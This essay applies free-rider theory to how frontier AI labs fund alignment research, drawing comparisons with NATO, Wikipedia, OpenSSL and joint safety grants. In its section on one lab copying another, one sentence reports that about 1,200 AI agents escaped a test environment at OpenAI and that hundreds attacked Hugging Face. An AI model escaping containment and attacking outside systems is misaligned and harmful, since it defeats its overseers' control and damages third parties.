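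Other researchers compared each ally's share of NATO's spending with its share of the benefits, which they estimated by averaging its shares of the alliance's economy, population and exposed borders. The two mostly matched from the mid-1960s to 2002 but not afterward, and Sandler and Shimizu conclude that free-riding had increased. The estimate of benefits is rough, however. Coastline counts as exposed border, so Canada is estimated to have received about 17% of NATO's benefits in 1999, when it paid 2% of the costs. That share of the benefits seems too high, since an invasion through the Arctic was unlikely.

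NATO also grew from 16 members to 28 between 1999 and 2009, one of the few field cases of a group gaining members. Several newcomers spent about 2% of their national product on defence when they joined and then cut back. The Czech Republic went from 2.00% in 1999 to 1.31% in 2010, and Romania from 2.03% in 2004 to 1.33% in 2010. These cuts are consistent with free-riding, but older members such as Germany and the Netherlands also cut their shares, and by 2010 a recession had strained every member's budget. Over the same period the American share rose from 3.02% to 4.60%, largely because of wars outside Europe.

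In *NATO at 70*, Kim and Sandler (2020) again found that large, rich allies carried heavier burdens than small ones from 2011 to 2017. They argue that Russian nationalism, terrorism and civil wars had made the benefits of NATO's spending more widely shared.

Large countries might spend more of their income on defence even without allies, because they have wider ambitions, so a correlation between size and burden may not come from free-riding. Oneal and Whatley (1996) pointed out in *The effect of alliance membership on national defense burdens, 1953–88* that researchers had rarely checked whether the same pattern appears among countries outside alliances. If it does, the figures for NATO are much weaker evidence for Olson's theory.

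### The burden in 2026

The NATO members that now spend the largest share of their income on defence are mostly small countries near Russia. *Defence Spending* (2026), from the Estonian research centre ICDS, gives NATO's estimates for the year as 5.33% of GDP for Lithuania, 5.11% for Estonia, 4.92% for Latvia and 4.68% for Poland. Dagens' *New estimates* lists the United States and Norway at 3.17% each. The American figure was 3.71% in 2014, according to The National's *Which Nato allies spend the most on defence* (2026).

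The old ordering still almost holds among the six largest economies. The United States is first, followed by Germany at 2.69%, the United Kingdom at 2.56%, France at 2.22%, Canada at 2.13% and Italy at 2.10%. Only Canada and Italy are out of order, by 0.03 percentage points.

Relative to income, the American share of the total has also changed less than one would expect from the arguments about it. The 2025 figures in this table come from Airforce Technology, and the earlier ones follow from Olson and Zeckhauser's data.

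| Year | US share of the allies' income | US share of their defence spending |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 63% | 74% |
| 1964 | 60% | 71% |
| 2025 | 52% | 60% |

In each of these years the United States paid between 1.15 and 1.18 times its share of income. Much of that money also pays for forces in Asia and the Middle East, so the multiple overstates what it spends on its allies. ICDS expects the American share to drop again in 2026, to about 57%, down from about 70% in 2021.

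Lithuania's 5.33% can still fit Olson and Zeckhauser's model, in which an ally is "large" if it puts a high value on defence for any reason, such as a position on the enemy's border. But it means that the size of a country's economy is a poor guide to its spending when some members are in much greater danger than others. Olson and Zeckhauser also expected free-riding to disappear in an all-out war or a period of exceptional insecurity. Britain, for example, kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 as American forces grew on its side.

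Promises have had an effect too. In 2014 the NATO allies agreed to aim to spend 2% of GDP on defence, and in 2025 they raised the target for core defence to 3.5% by 2035. ICDS counts ten allies that will be only slightly above 2.0% in 2026. Countries that considered only their own best level of defence would be unlikely to cluster just above a round number. These allies seem to be spending just enough to avoid blame or American anger.

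### Allies and labs

NATO had 15 members when Olson and Zeckhauser studied it, not far above the number of frontier labs. The main difference between the two groups is that labs are rivals. Firms gain when a competitor goes bankrupt, but Olson and Zeckhauser observed that an ally loses if another member falls to the enemy. Lithuania's tanks don't threaten Poland, whereas a lab that helps fund a rival's safety may help the rival sell more, so it has a reason to hold back that allies mostly lack.

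Contributions are also far easier to see in NATO than among AI labs, because NATO's annual reports have compared members' spending on a common definition since 1963 (NATO 2026). Even so, planned and actual spending differ. Airforce Technology reported that every ally had reached 2% of GDP in 2025, but ICDS says that revised figures based on actual spending put Czechia, Slovenia and Albania below it. No comparable accounts exist for labs' alignment research, so a lab that announced a target could miss it by much more without anyone noticing.

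The lesson about private benefits applies more easily to AI labs. Work that makes a lab's own chatbot more reliable mainly benefits that lab, much as troops on a country's border mainly protect that country. Research into rare catastrophic failures is closer to the early nuclear deterrent, which protected the whole alliance. The NATO record suggests that the largest funder would cover a greater share of the second kind of research than of the first, and that a single total for "safety spending" would hide this difference.

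### When China blocked Wikipedia

In October 2005 the Chinese government blocked Wikipedia in mainland China. The Chinese-language edition suddenly lost many of its readers and editors, but people in Taiwan, Hong Kong, Singapore and elsewhere could still read and edit it. The remaining editors had not chosen to shrink the group, so the block came close to an experiment on group size.

*Group Size and Incentives to Contribute* (Zhang and Zhu, 2011) compares these unblocked editors' contributions before and after the block. In the BBV model, each remaining editor should contribute more because others contribute less. The unblocked editors instead contributed 42.8% less on average. Total work therefore fell both because many editors were gone and because those who remained did less.

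Zhang and Zhu explain this through what they call social benefits, which people get from contributing to a group and which grow with both the size of the contribution and the size of the group. An editor who enjoys being read and appreciated has less reason to write after losing half the audience. Social benefits are similar to the warm glow of giving to charity, except that they increase with group size.

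That difference decides the direction of the effect. Take contributors with budgets of 100 who put a weight of 0.9 on private use.

| What else the contributor values | Each gives in a group of ten | Each gives in a group of five |
|---|---|---|
| Total only (0.1) | 1.10 | 2.17 |
| Total (0.08) and own contribution (0.02) | 3.02 | 3.85 |
| Total (0.08) and own contribution (0.004 for each member) | 5.06 | 3.85 |

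A fixed private reward from giving (a "warm glow") reduces free-riding, but each member of a smaller group still gives more. Members each give less after the others leave only if the private reward grows with the size of the group.

Two further findings favour this account. Zhang and Zhu report that editors who placed more value on social benefits cut back more. According to a summary in the blog post *Dividing the Chinese Wikipedia*, the fall was larger among editors who had personal discussion pages and among those whose collaborators were behind the block. To check other explanations, described in the study's web appendix, Zhang and Zhu looked at the same weeks of 2003 and 2004, in case editors always slow down in November. They also repeated the main analysis on new articles, in case the fall reflected only fewer quarrels over controversial ones.

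Some of the effect may come from the work itself. Editors correct, extend and argue with one another's articles, so when half of them leave, the rest have less to respond to. An editor would then write less even if she didn't care about company or recognition. Alignment research is similar, since a new method gives other researchers something to test and improve. The two explanations lead to similar predictions about group size, but the right response to a group that has become too small would depend on which is correct.

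Wikipedia is a poor model of frontier labs in most respects. Its many editors are unpaid and don't compete for customers. Their contributions are also more visible than those of NATO members, because every edit is public and carries a user name or an IP address. The editors are more like the labs' researchers. Alignment researchers who publish get citations, invitations and job offers, and they get more of these when more researchers elsewhere read their papers. If researchers have a say in what their lab publishes, adding labs could increase how much each one shares. The Wikipedia result is of little use if executives make that decision with a rival's next product in mind.

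### OpenSSL before and after Heartbleed

Competing companies also share a lot of software. OpenSSL is an open-source library, free for anyone to use and change, that encrypts traffic between computers. By 2014 much of the web relied on it, as did some of the richest companies in the world. A handful of developers maintained it, mostly without pay, and the project received about $2,000 a year in donations. In April 2014 researchers disclosed Heartbleed, a bug that had been in released versions of OpenSSL for two years and let attackers read passwords and encryption keys from a server's memory.

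Free-riding explains why few companies funded OpenSSL, since each could download the library for nothing and a donation would have improved it for competitors as much as for the donor. But it does not explain why no company funded it. Hiring two or three developers would have cost a large company far less than a breach of its own servers, so the users were a privileged group in Olson's sense, and by Oliver and Marwell's argument a group that large should have contained at least one company willing to pay. The simplest explanation is that hardly anyone knew how little money the project had. The BBV model assumes that every party can see total provision, but companies using OpenSSL saw only a library that worked.

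Within weeks of the disclosure, the Linux Foundation, a nonprofit that supports open-source projects, set up a joint fund called the Core Infrastructure Initiative. Amazon, Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM, Intel, Cisco and others each pledged at least $100,000 a year for three years. A flat sum from companies of very different sizes looks more like a membership fee than like the largest user paying most. Companies can also contribute in other ways, and Google's engineers were among those who had found the flaw.

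### The joint grant of 2026

AI companies have since joined these funds. In March 2026 the Linux Foundation (2026) announced $12.5 million in grants from Anthropic, Amazon Web Services (AWS), GitHub, Google, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and OpenAI. Two of its security programmes, Alpha-Omega and the Open Source Security Foundation, manage the money. Google and Microsoft were among Alpha-Omega's first corporate backers four years earlier, and it has since made more than 70 grants totalling over $20 million.

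The seven names belong to five corporate groups, as Google's *Our latest investment in open source security for the AI era* counts Microsoft and GitHub together. Only AWS has published its own figure, an additional $2.5 million for Alpha-Omega. That is exactly a fifth of the $12.5 million total, so the five groups may have split the bill equally. If they did, Anthropic and OpenAI paid as much as Google, which is far larger and has more software to protect. Under the BBV model, the largest group would have paid most or all of the bill.

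The sum is small enough that the companies' sizes may not matter. At $2.5 million, no company on the list has to give up anything it would notice, and refusing while four rivals pay would look bad in the announcement. Equal shares are also easy to agree on. If the bill were a thousand times larger, the companies would find it much harder to avoid the question of who benefits most, and equal shares would burden the smaller labs far more.

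The funders also had a particular reason to pay, because AI tools had begun to find flaws in open-source code faster than volunteers could deal with them. AWS cites Anthropic's report that its Claude Opus 4.6 model had found and validated more than 500 serious vulnerabilities. Greg Kroah-Hartman, who works on the Linux kernel, said that grants alone would not solve the problem that AI tools were causing for security teams, and that maintainers needed help sorting the reports. The companies that build such tools are partly paying for work that their own products create. They also get safer software for their own servers and a chance to show their security tools to thousands of developers.

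Of the field cases here, this one is the most similar to frontier labs funding alignment research, since three of the five groups, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, are frontier labs by any definition. There are few members, they compete with each other, and a neutral organisation spends the money. Outsiders can see the total but not most of the shares. That is more than they usually learn about a lab's alignment budget, but much less than NATO publishes.

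Rivalry probably does less harm in shared software than it would in alignment research. All five groups already run the same open-source code, so a repaired library gives none of them an advantage, and a company keeps no useful secret by refusing to help. An alignment method that makes models follow instructions more reliably can win customers for the first lab to use it. Research that offers no such advantage, such as tests for whether a model is hiding its goals, should be easier for labs to fund together. But even OpenSSL, which gave its users no advantage over one another, was short of money until it failed publicly.

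## What AI labs spend, publish and fund together

No frontier AI lab regularly reports what it spends on alignment research. The first International AI Safety Report, published in January 2025, noted a lack of direct studies of safety investment in the AI market, and little has filled that gap since. Outsiders now know far more about the labs' total spending, but they still have to guess how much of it goes to alignment.

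The best new source on lab spending is Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files in the United States before it first sells shares to the public. But according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, Anthropic does not disclose how it decides the split of its computing power between training, research and serving customers. If outsiders cannot separate research from training, they cannot work out how much computing power goes to alignment research.

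### What outsiders can measure

Anthropic's biggest expense is computing power. The company spent $8.95 billion on it and other infrastructure in the first half of 2026. Tom's Hardware estimates that at least $5.93 billion of this went to training, research and the company's own use of Claude. The published accounts don't give alignment's share of that $5.93 billion, which would be $59 million at 1% and nearly $1.2 billion at 20%.

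Even a published alignment budget would not show how much a lab contributes. Training a model to ask before it deletes a customer's files is alignment work, since the model then does what its developers intend, but it is also product work, since customers pay for a model they can trust with their files. An accountant could put it under either heading. Trout argues more generally that investments in safety are hard to separate from improvements in product quality. Anthropic also lists misalignment as a business risk in its IPO filing, where the first of 88 risk factors, according to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, is that its models may behave in unintended or misaligned ways. And in the BBV model, only work that other labs can use counts as a contribution, so a lab that has a large alignment budget but keeps most of its results secret might contribute very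 little.

Staff numbers avoid some of this, because a lab usually knows who is on its alignment team. But the public figures come mostly from people who have left. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told Fortune in August 2024 that about 30 people at the company had worked on the safety of artificial general intelligence and that about 16 remained. A headcount also doesn't measure how much compute each researcher gets, and 16 people with a large allocation may achieve more than 30 without one. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the industry, keeps a daily archive of Anthropic's and OpenAI's job advertisements, which it describes in *Leading AI companies*. With some work, researchers could use the archive to check whether alignment vacancies keep pace with other vacancies.

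Publications are easier to count. *How Much of AI Labs' Research Is Safety?* covers 59 posts from OpenAI (2016 to 2025), 86 from Anthropic (2021 to 2025) and 233 papers from Google DeepMind, whose index starts in 2023. A language model estimated from each title how likely the item was to be about safety, and the researchers rounded each estimate to yes or no. OpenAI averages about six posts a year, so two posts can shift its yearly safety share by a third.

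The researchers advise discounting the difference between DeepMind and the other two labs, because adding a paper to an index is not the same as putting a post on the company's front page. They think DeepMind's share is closer to the share of time its researchers spend on safety. Counting publications also gives a week's work by two people the same weight as a year's work by twenty. But a publication count is closer than any budget to a contribution as defined in the BBV model, because rivals can read what a lab publishes.

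Outside ratings, such as the July 2026 ranking of nine companies, depend heavily on what companies disclose, so a lab can improve its grade by publishing a better safety policy without funding any more research.

### OpenAI's pledge of a fifth of its compute

OpenAI did once put a number on its alignment effort. In July 2023 it promised 20% of the compute it had secured to date, over four years, to a new team for "superalignment", its word for keeping control of AI systems much smarter than people. The team's leaders, chief scientist Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, both resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI disbanded the team, which Trout describes as the only one at the company dedicated to controlling future superhuman systems.

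The evidence that OpenAI fell short of the promised 20% comes from Leike and several unnamed people cited by Fortune. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes struggled for compute, but he gave no figure. Days later Fortune reported that its sources said the team had never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI's leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for chips.

OpenAI promised twenty percent of the computing capacity it had "secured to date," which is a fixed amount, and the company was growing very fast. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users Explorer* estimates OpenAI's computing capacity in units of Nvidia's H100 chip.

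| Year | Estimated capacity (H100 equivalents) | A fifth of the 2023 capacity, as a share |
|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 103,000 | 20% |
| 2024 | 386,000 | 5% |
| 2025 | 1,700,000 | 1.2% |

Even if OpenAI had fully kept its promise, the team might have had only about 1% of the company's compute two years later. The share would be larger if "secured" included chips that OpenAI had ordered but not yet received. If OpenAI had instead pledged 20% of the compute it had each year, the team would have had sixteen times as much by 2025.

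However, the episode is poor evidence of free-riding. Neither Leike nor Fortune's sources suggested that OpenAI's leaders were relying on Anthropic or Google to do the work. They described competition for chips inside one company, which could also happen at a lab with no rivals to copy from. It looks more like the result of leaders giving alignment little weight, or placing a high value on releasing products, than a response to other labs' contributions.

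### The labs' size and their alignment effort

The table covers the four companies that people most often count as frontier labs. Anthropic's figure is its operating costs, because a company that raises money from investors can spend much more than it earns. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* gives Anthropic's 2025 revenue as $4.59 billion and its operating loss as $8.06 billion, so the company spent about $12.7 billion. The figures for Meta and for Alphabet, Google's parent company, are the capital spending in their annual results.

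| Company | Size | Public signs of alignment effort |
|---|---|---|
| Google | Alphabet's capital spending, 2025: $91.4 billion | 233 DeepMind papers on all subjects, 2023 to 2025; no published budget |
| Meta | Capital spending, 2025: $72.2 billion | No comparable count; no published budget |
| OpenAI | Revenue, 2025: about $13 billion (unnamed sources) | 59 posts on all subjects, 2016 to 2025; 20% pledge of 2023, not met (unnamed sources); about 16 staff on general AI safety, August 2024 (a former employee) |
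| Anthropic | Operating costs, 2025: $12.7 billion | 86 posts on all subjects, 2021 to 2025; no published budget |

The right-hand column has little data, but enough to reject the strictest prediction, that among labs equally concerned about alignment, the largest pays for all alignment research. Anthropic's costs in 2025 were about 14% of Alphabet's capital spending, yet Anthropic has published alignment research since its early years, including Constitutional AI in 2022. Its revenue in 2023 was only $41 million.

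That rejection depends on treating Alphabet's money as Google DeepMind's. Much of Alphabet's capital spending pays for data centres that serve search, advertising and cloud customers. The gap between the labs is narrower when measured in AI compute. Epoch AI's median estimates put OpenAI and Google DeepMind in the lead at the end of 2025, so the largest corporation did not clearly have the largest lab.

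The milder prediction, that the biggest lab pays for the largest share of alignment research, cannot be checked from these figures. Google could spend as many dollars on alignment as Anthropic does while devoting one seventh as large a fraction of its resources to it. DeepMind's longer list of papers fits the prediction, but the list covers every subject DeepMind works on.

The other prediction is that each lab contributes less as more labs enter, and many have entered. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh, 2026) cites The Economist's count of 29 new research companies in two years, which together raised $23 billion. One of these "neolabs" is Safe Superintelligence, which Sutskever founded a month after he left OpenAI. It has reportedly raised $8 billion, and its single stated goal is a safe superintelligent system.

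Testing this prediction requires knowing what percentage of its budget each lab spends on alignment, which no lab publishes. Dollar spending is a poor test because budgets are growing so fast that it can rise even as the percentage falls. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows about fourfold a year. If five equal labs have budgets of 100 and a concern for alignment of 0.1, each gives 2.17. If five more labs enter and all ten have budgets of 400, each gives 4.40, which is about twice as much but only 1.1% of its budget instead of 2.2%.

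From what is known, many neolabs seem closer to fragmentation than to entry. Sutskever came from OpenAI, as did Mira Murati, who founded Thinking Machines Lab. A safety-minded newcomer also adds nothing to other labs' research unless it publishes, and Singh reports that only slightly more than half of the neolabs had released any code. If Safe Superintelligence kept its findings to itself, the older labs would have no reason to cut their own research.

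### Do some labs simply care more?

If Anthropic pays more than its size would suggest, it may just care more about alignment than its rivals do. Its legal form gives this some support. As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic has to balance its shareholders' interests with its stated public purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. A trust whose members have no financial stake in the company generally has the power to elect most of its board.

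Anthropic would have to care much more about alignment than Google does before it contributed to shared research. If Alphabet's capital spending and Anthropic's costs are used as the two budgets, and Google's weight on alignment is 0.02, Anthropic's weight would have to be above about 0.126, more than six times Google's. That is possible, but the ratio would be much smaller if only DeepMind's allocation counted as Google's budget.

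This explanation can fit any result, because whichever lab spent the most could be said to care the most. Testing it would require evidence of concern other than spending, and the obvious candidates are weak. Mowshowitz (2026), a commentator who has followed Anthropic closely, reads its prospectus in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* as playing down both the dangers of AI and the company's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety. But companies write prospectuses to reassure investors, so a prospectus is as weak a guide to concern as a mission statement.

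Two other explanations also fit. Most of Anthropic's revenue comes from businesses that pay for its models by use, and these customers have good reason to want a model that follows instructions, so alignment work may be worth more to Anthropic than to a company that relies on advertising, even if their leaders have the same values. Researchers also move to labs that share their priorities. Leike joined Anthropic in May 2024 to continue the kind of work he had led at OpenAI. When people who care about alignment leave one lab for another, they change how much each lab cares about it and widen the gap between the two.

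### What the labs fund together

Money that labs give to a common fund is much easier to observe than their internal spending. It is also close to a pure contribution in the BBV sense, because the recipients are mostly outside researchers who publish.

| Fund | Total | Labs and technology companies that gave | Published shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Safety Fund, October 2023 | More than $10 million | Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI | None |
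| The Alignment Project, July 2025 to February 2026 | £15 million, later £27 million | Anthropic and Amazon Web Services, later OpenAI and Microsoft | OpenAI £5.6 million |
| Fund for mathematicians, October 2026 | $15 million in money and resources | OpenAI, Anthropic | OpenAI $5 million |

The Frontier Model Forum set up the AI Safety Fund to pay for independent research. Besides the Forum's four member companies, the first donors included the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The announcement did not include the companies' share of the money.

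The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, runs a fund called the Alignment Project. Other governments and philanthropists also pay into it, so the labs supply only part of the total. In February 2026, OpenAI's £5.6 million (about $7.5 million) made up about a fifth of the fund.

The newest of the three funds will pay mathematicians to check research that AI systems have produced, which is unrelated to alignment. Its funders are OpenAI, Anthropic and the Simons Foundation, which supports mathematics and science, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Pledges $5 Million for Mathematicians Reviewing AI Research* (2026). OpenAI is contributing a third of the total, which matches an equal split among the three partners. Amazon's fifth of the March 2026 open-source security grant is consistent with an equal split among five. We can infer little from either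 sum about who would pay for something expensive.

These amounts are tiny compared with the donors' budgets. The Alignment Project is worth about $36 million at the exchange rate implied by OpenAI's contribution. Anthropic spent at least $33 million a day on compute for training, research and internal use in the first half of 2026, so the fund would have paid for little more than one day of it. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI spent around $5 billion on research compute in 2024. OpenAI's gift to the Alignment Project is 0.15% of that, and a smaller fraction of what it spends now.

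The 0.15% figure doesn't measure labs' total spending on alignment, because they do most of their alignment work in-house, where they can choose the problems, hire the people and use the results first. The small grants show only how little labs will pay when others get nearly all of the benefit, which is the case where the theory predicts the largest shortfall.

Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, reports that the nonprofit Redwood Research runs on a $36 million grant from the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving. That grant is about as large as the Alignment Project. Stan estimates the next wave of philanthropic money at $40 billion a year, but it depends on two AI companies going public. According to Mint, Anthropic's seven founders have made non-binding pledges to eventually give away 80% of their shares.

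Such a wave would make shareholders, not labs, the main funders of alignment research outside the companies. With five equal labs that all contribute, the BBV model predicts that a unit of philanthropy raises total research by only 0.02 units, because the labs together cut their spending by 0.98. But the labs cannot cut below zero, and a sum near $40 billion would soon exceed what they now contribute. Some of the work also has no close substitute inside a lab. OpenAI could not have expected people to trust its own investigation as much as Redwood's.

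The labs may soon have larger costs to share. In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, called for an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He modelled it on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority, through which American brokers regulate themselves. According to the Lithuanian news report *„OpenAI“, „Anthropic“ ir „Google“ nori sukurti DI standartų instituciją* (Diena.lt), Hassabis wrote that the funding should be substantial and should probably come mostly from the industry, to attract good staff and pay for large-scale tests. OpenAI says it is working on the idea with Anthropic and Google.

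FINRA, the American brokers' self-regulatory body, charges its members fees that rise with their revenue. A similar rule for AI labs' funding of alignment research would work like the fixed percentages NATO used to divide the cost of its pipelines. No lab could save money by waiting for the others to pay, and the largest would pay the most because the formula would require it.

Trout describes a precedent from nuclear power. After the 1979 Three Mile Island accident, American operators set up an institute to inspect one another's plants and spread good practice, because they realised that an accident at any plant would damage them all. Only members of the institute can buy insurance from the industry's own mutual insurer, which makes the insurance a selective incentive in Olson's terms. AI labs have no equivalent yet, and Trout proposes compulsory insurance for catastrophic risks partly because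 a jointly owned insurer could also pay for safety research. He does not expect it to fund entirely new ways of building AI that have no bearing on the products it insures.

### When one lab copies another

On September 12, 2026, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published an essay calling on the industry to slow the development of its most capable models until safety research caught up. He committed Anthropic to taking the first step unilaterally by giving outside evaluators continuing access much like that of employees, with offices, badges and company laptops, so that they could watch its safety practices. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called this a great idea and said OpenAI would do the same, according to the Los Angeles Times' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

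In the BBV model, by contrast, labs cut their own research funding when another lab increases its funding. If one of five equal labs, each with a concern of 0.1, committed to one more unit of research, the other four would together cut theirs by 0.97 units. OpenAI's pledge is weak evidence about research funding, so it does not refute the model.

Evaluators inside one lab produce little that another lab can use. They make the lab's own conduct safer, or at least easier to check, so OpenAI gets no alignment method from Anthropic's evaluators and has little to free-ride on. The incentives are closer to those for care under the weakest-link rule, where a lab has more reason to be careful when the others are. Hosting evaluators also costs a lab far less than moving a tenth of its chips from products to alignment research. Desks and laptops are cheap for companies of this size, and the main drawback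 is the risk of leaks or an embarrassing report.

The two companies were also reacting to the same events. In July about 1,200 AI agents had escaped from a test environment at OpenAI, and hundreds of them had attacked Hugging Face, as Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* describes. Just before Amodei's essay, an Anthropic researcher had resigned with a public warning. OpenAI had at least as much reason as Anthropic to reassure people, and might have invited evaluators in anyway. Finally, companies may not spend what they pledge, as OpenAI's 2023 promise showed.

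In the rest of his plan, Amodei wants the labs to agree, with governments' help, on common safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. In Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic will host the evaluators whatever others do, but will slow its own development only if the whole industry does. That fits the race models, in which a lab that holds back alone gives up much of the prize for a small part of the possible gain in safety.

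Altman promised to copy one decision, not to match Anthropic's spending from then on. A true matching pledge could raise research funding a lot. Suppose two labs with budgets of 100 each promise to match any contribution by the other. A lab that gives 10 units then causes 20 units of research to exist. With a concern of 0.1, each lab's best choice is to give exactly 10, and the total of 20 is the efficient level. Without the promise, the two would fund 10.53 between them. Matching halves what each lab pays for a unit of shared research, so the contribution that is best for each lab is also best for both. It works only if each lab can verify what the other has spent, since a lab could otherwise claim a match for work it was going to do anyway.

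### What antitrust law allows

Rival companies that make agreements with each other have to consider antitrust law. The main US statute, the Sherman Act, forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, argues that the possibility of an antitrust case may deter labs from working together on safety, even if the fear has little basis. Anthropic asked the US government for guidance on this in 2024. Also that year, US agencies withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors.

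The law is more lenient toward joint research than toward a joint slowdown. Felstead lists kinds of cooperation that labs might want, including testing one another's models, reporting accidents to one another, exchanging alignment methods and sharing compute for safety work. Labs already do some of this. In 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of a pilot in which they evaluated each other's models. Kitson (2026) reports in *OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agree to collaborate on AI safety* that the three companies had been working together for several weeks by mid-September.

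Several antitrust officials have said that such work needs no exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Jonathan Kanter, who formerly led the Justice Department's antitrust division, as saying that the law does not prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety and security. Stanley Woodward, who leads the division now, offered to meet any frontier lab with a concern and pointed to a 2014 policy statement that reassured companies about sharing information on cyberattacks. That statement covers technical material, such as signs of an attack, and excludes prices, costs, output, customers and business plans.

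By analogy, two labs could probably exchange a method for detecting hidden goals in a model without much legal risk, but would risk legal trouble if they also discussed when to release their next models. Labs that want more certainty can ask the Justice Department to review a specific plan in advance. A federal law on cooperative research also gives joint projects some protection by directing courts to weigh a project's benefits against its harms and by sparing partners who register their project from paying triple damages. Lawyers at Holland & Knight consider this protection only partial for agreements about the pace of development.

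An agreement to slow down is riskier because a court could see it as rivals restricting their output. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* reports that AI companies approached both Congress and federal regulators about a broad exemption for a coordinated slowdown. To Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, companies that ask for regulation and an exemption together seem to want protection from competitors. In September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, alleging that they had agreed to slow AI down. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) notes that the complaint relies on the companies' own public statements, including Amodei's that coordination would need an antitrust waiver. The question was still open in November, when the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) asked its contributors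 whether existing law can already distinguish real safety cooperation from a cartel.

Antitrust law is therefore a weak justification for the small size of the joint alignment funds. Donors to the AI Safety Fund or the Alignment Project give money to a third party, which pays researchers, and nobody has to agree on products or prices. The law could matter more if the labs made a binding agreement to use 20% of their compute for alignment research, because some of that compute would otherwise have gone to products, and a plaintiff could call the agreement a limit on output.

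The law also makes it harder to solve the free-rider problem by restricting results to the labs that fund them. Labs would have a stronger reason to pay for joint research if only contributors could use it, but a small developer that could not afford the fee might complain that its largest rivals had shut it out. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian lab Cohere, has already accused the dominant American labs of building a "cartel" under cover of safety. Mondaq advises companies to consider whom a joint project might exclude before they start it. Opening the results to everyone would answer complaints about exclusion, but each lab would again have a reason to let the others pay.
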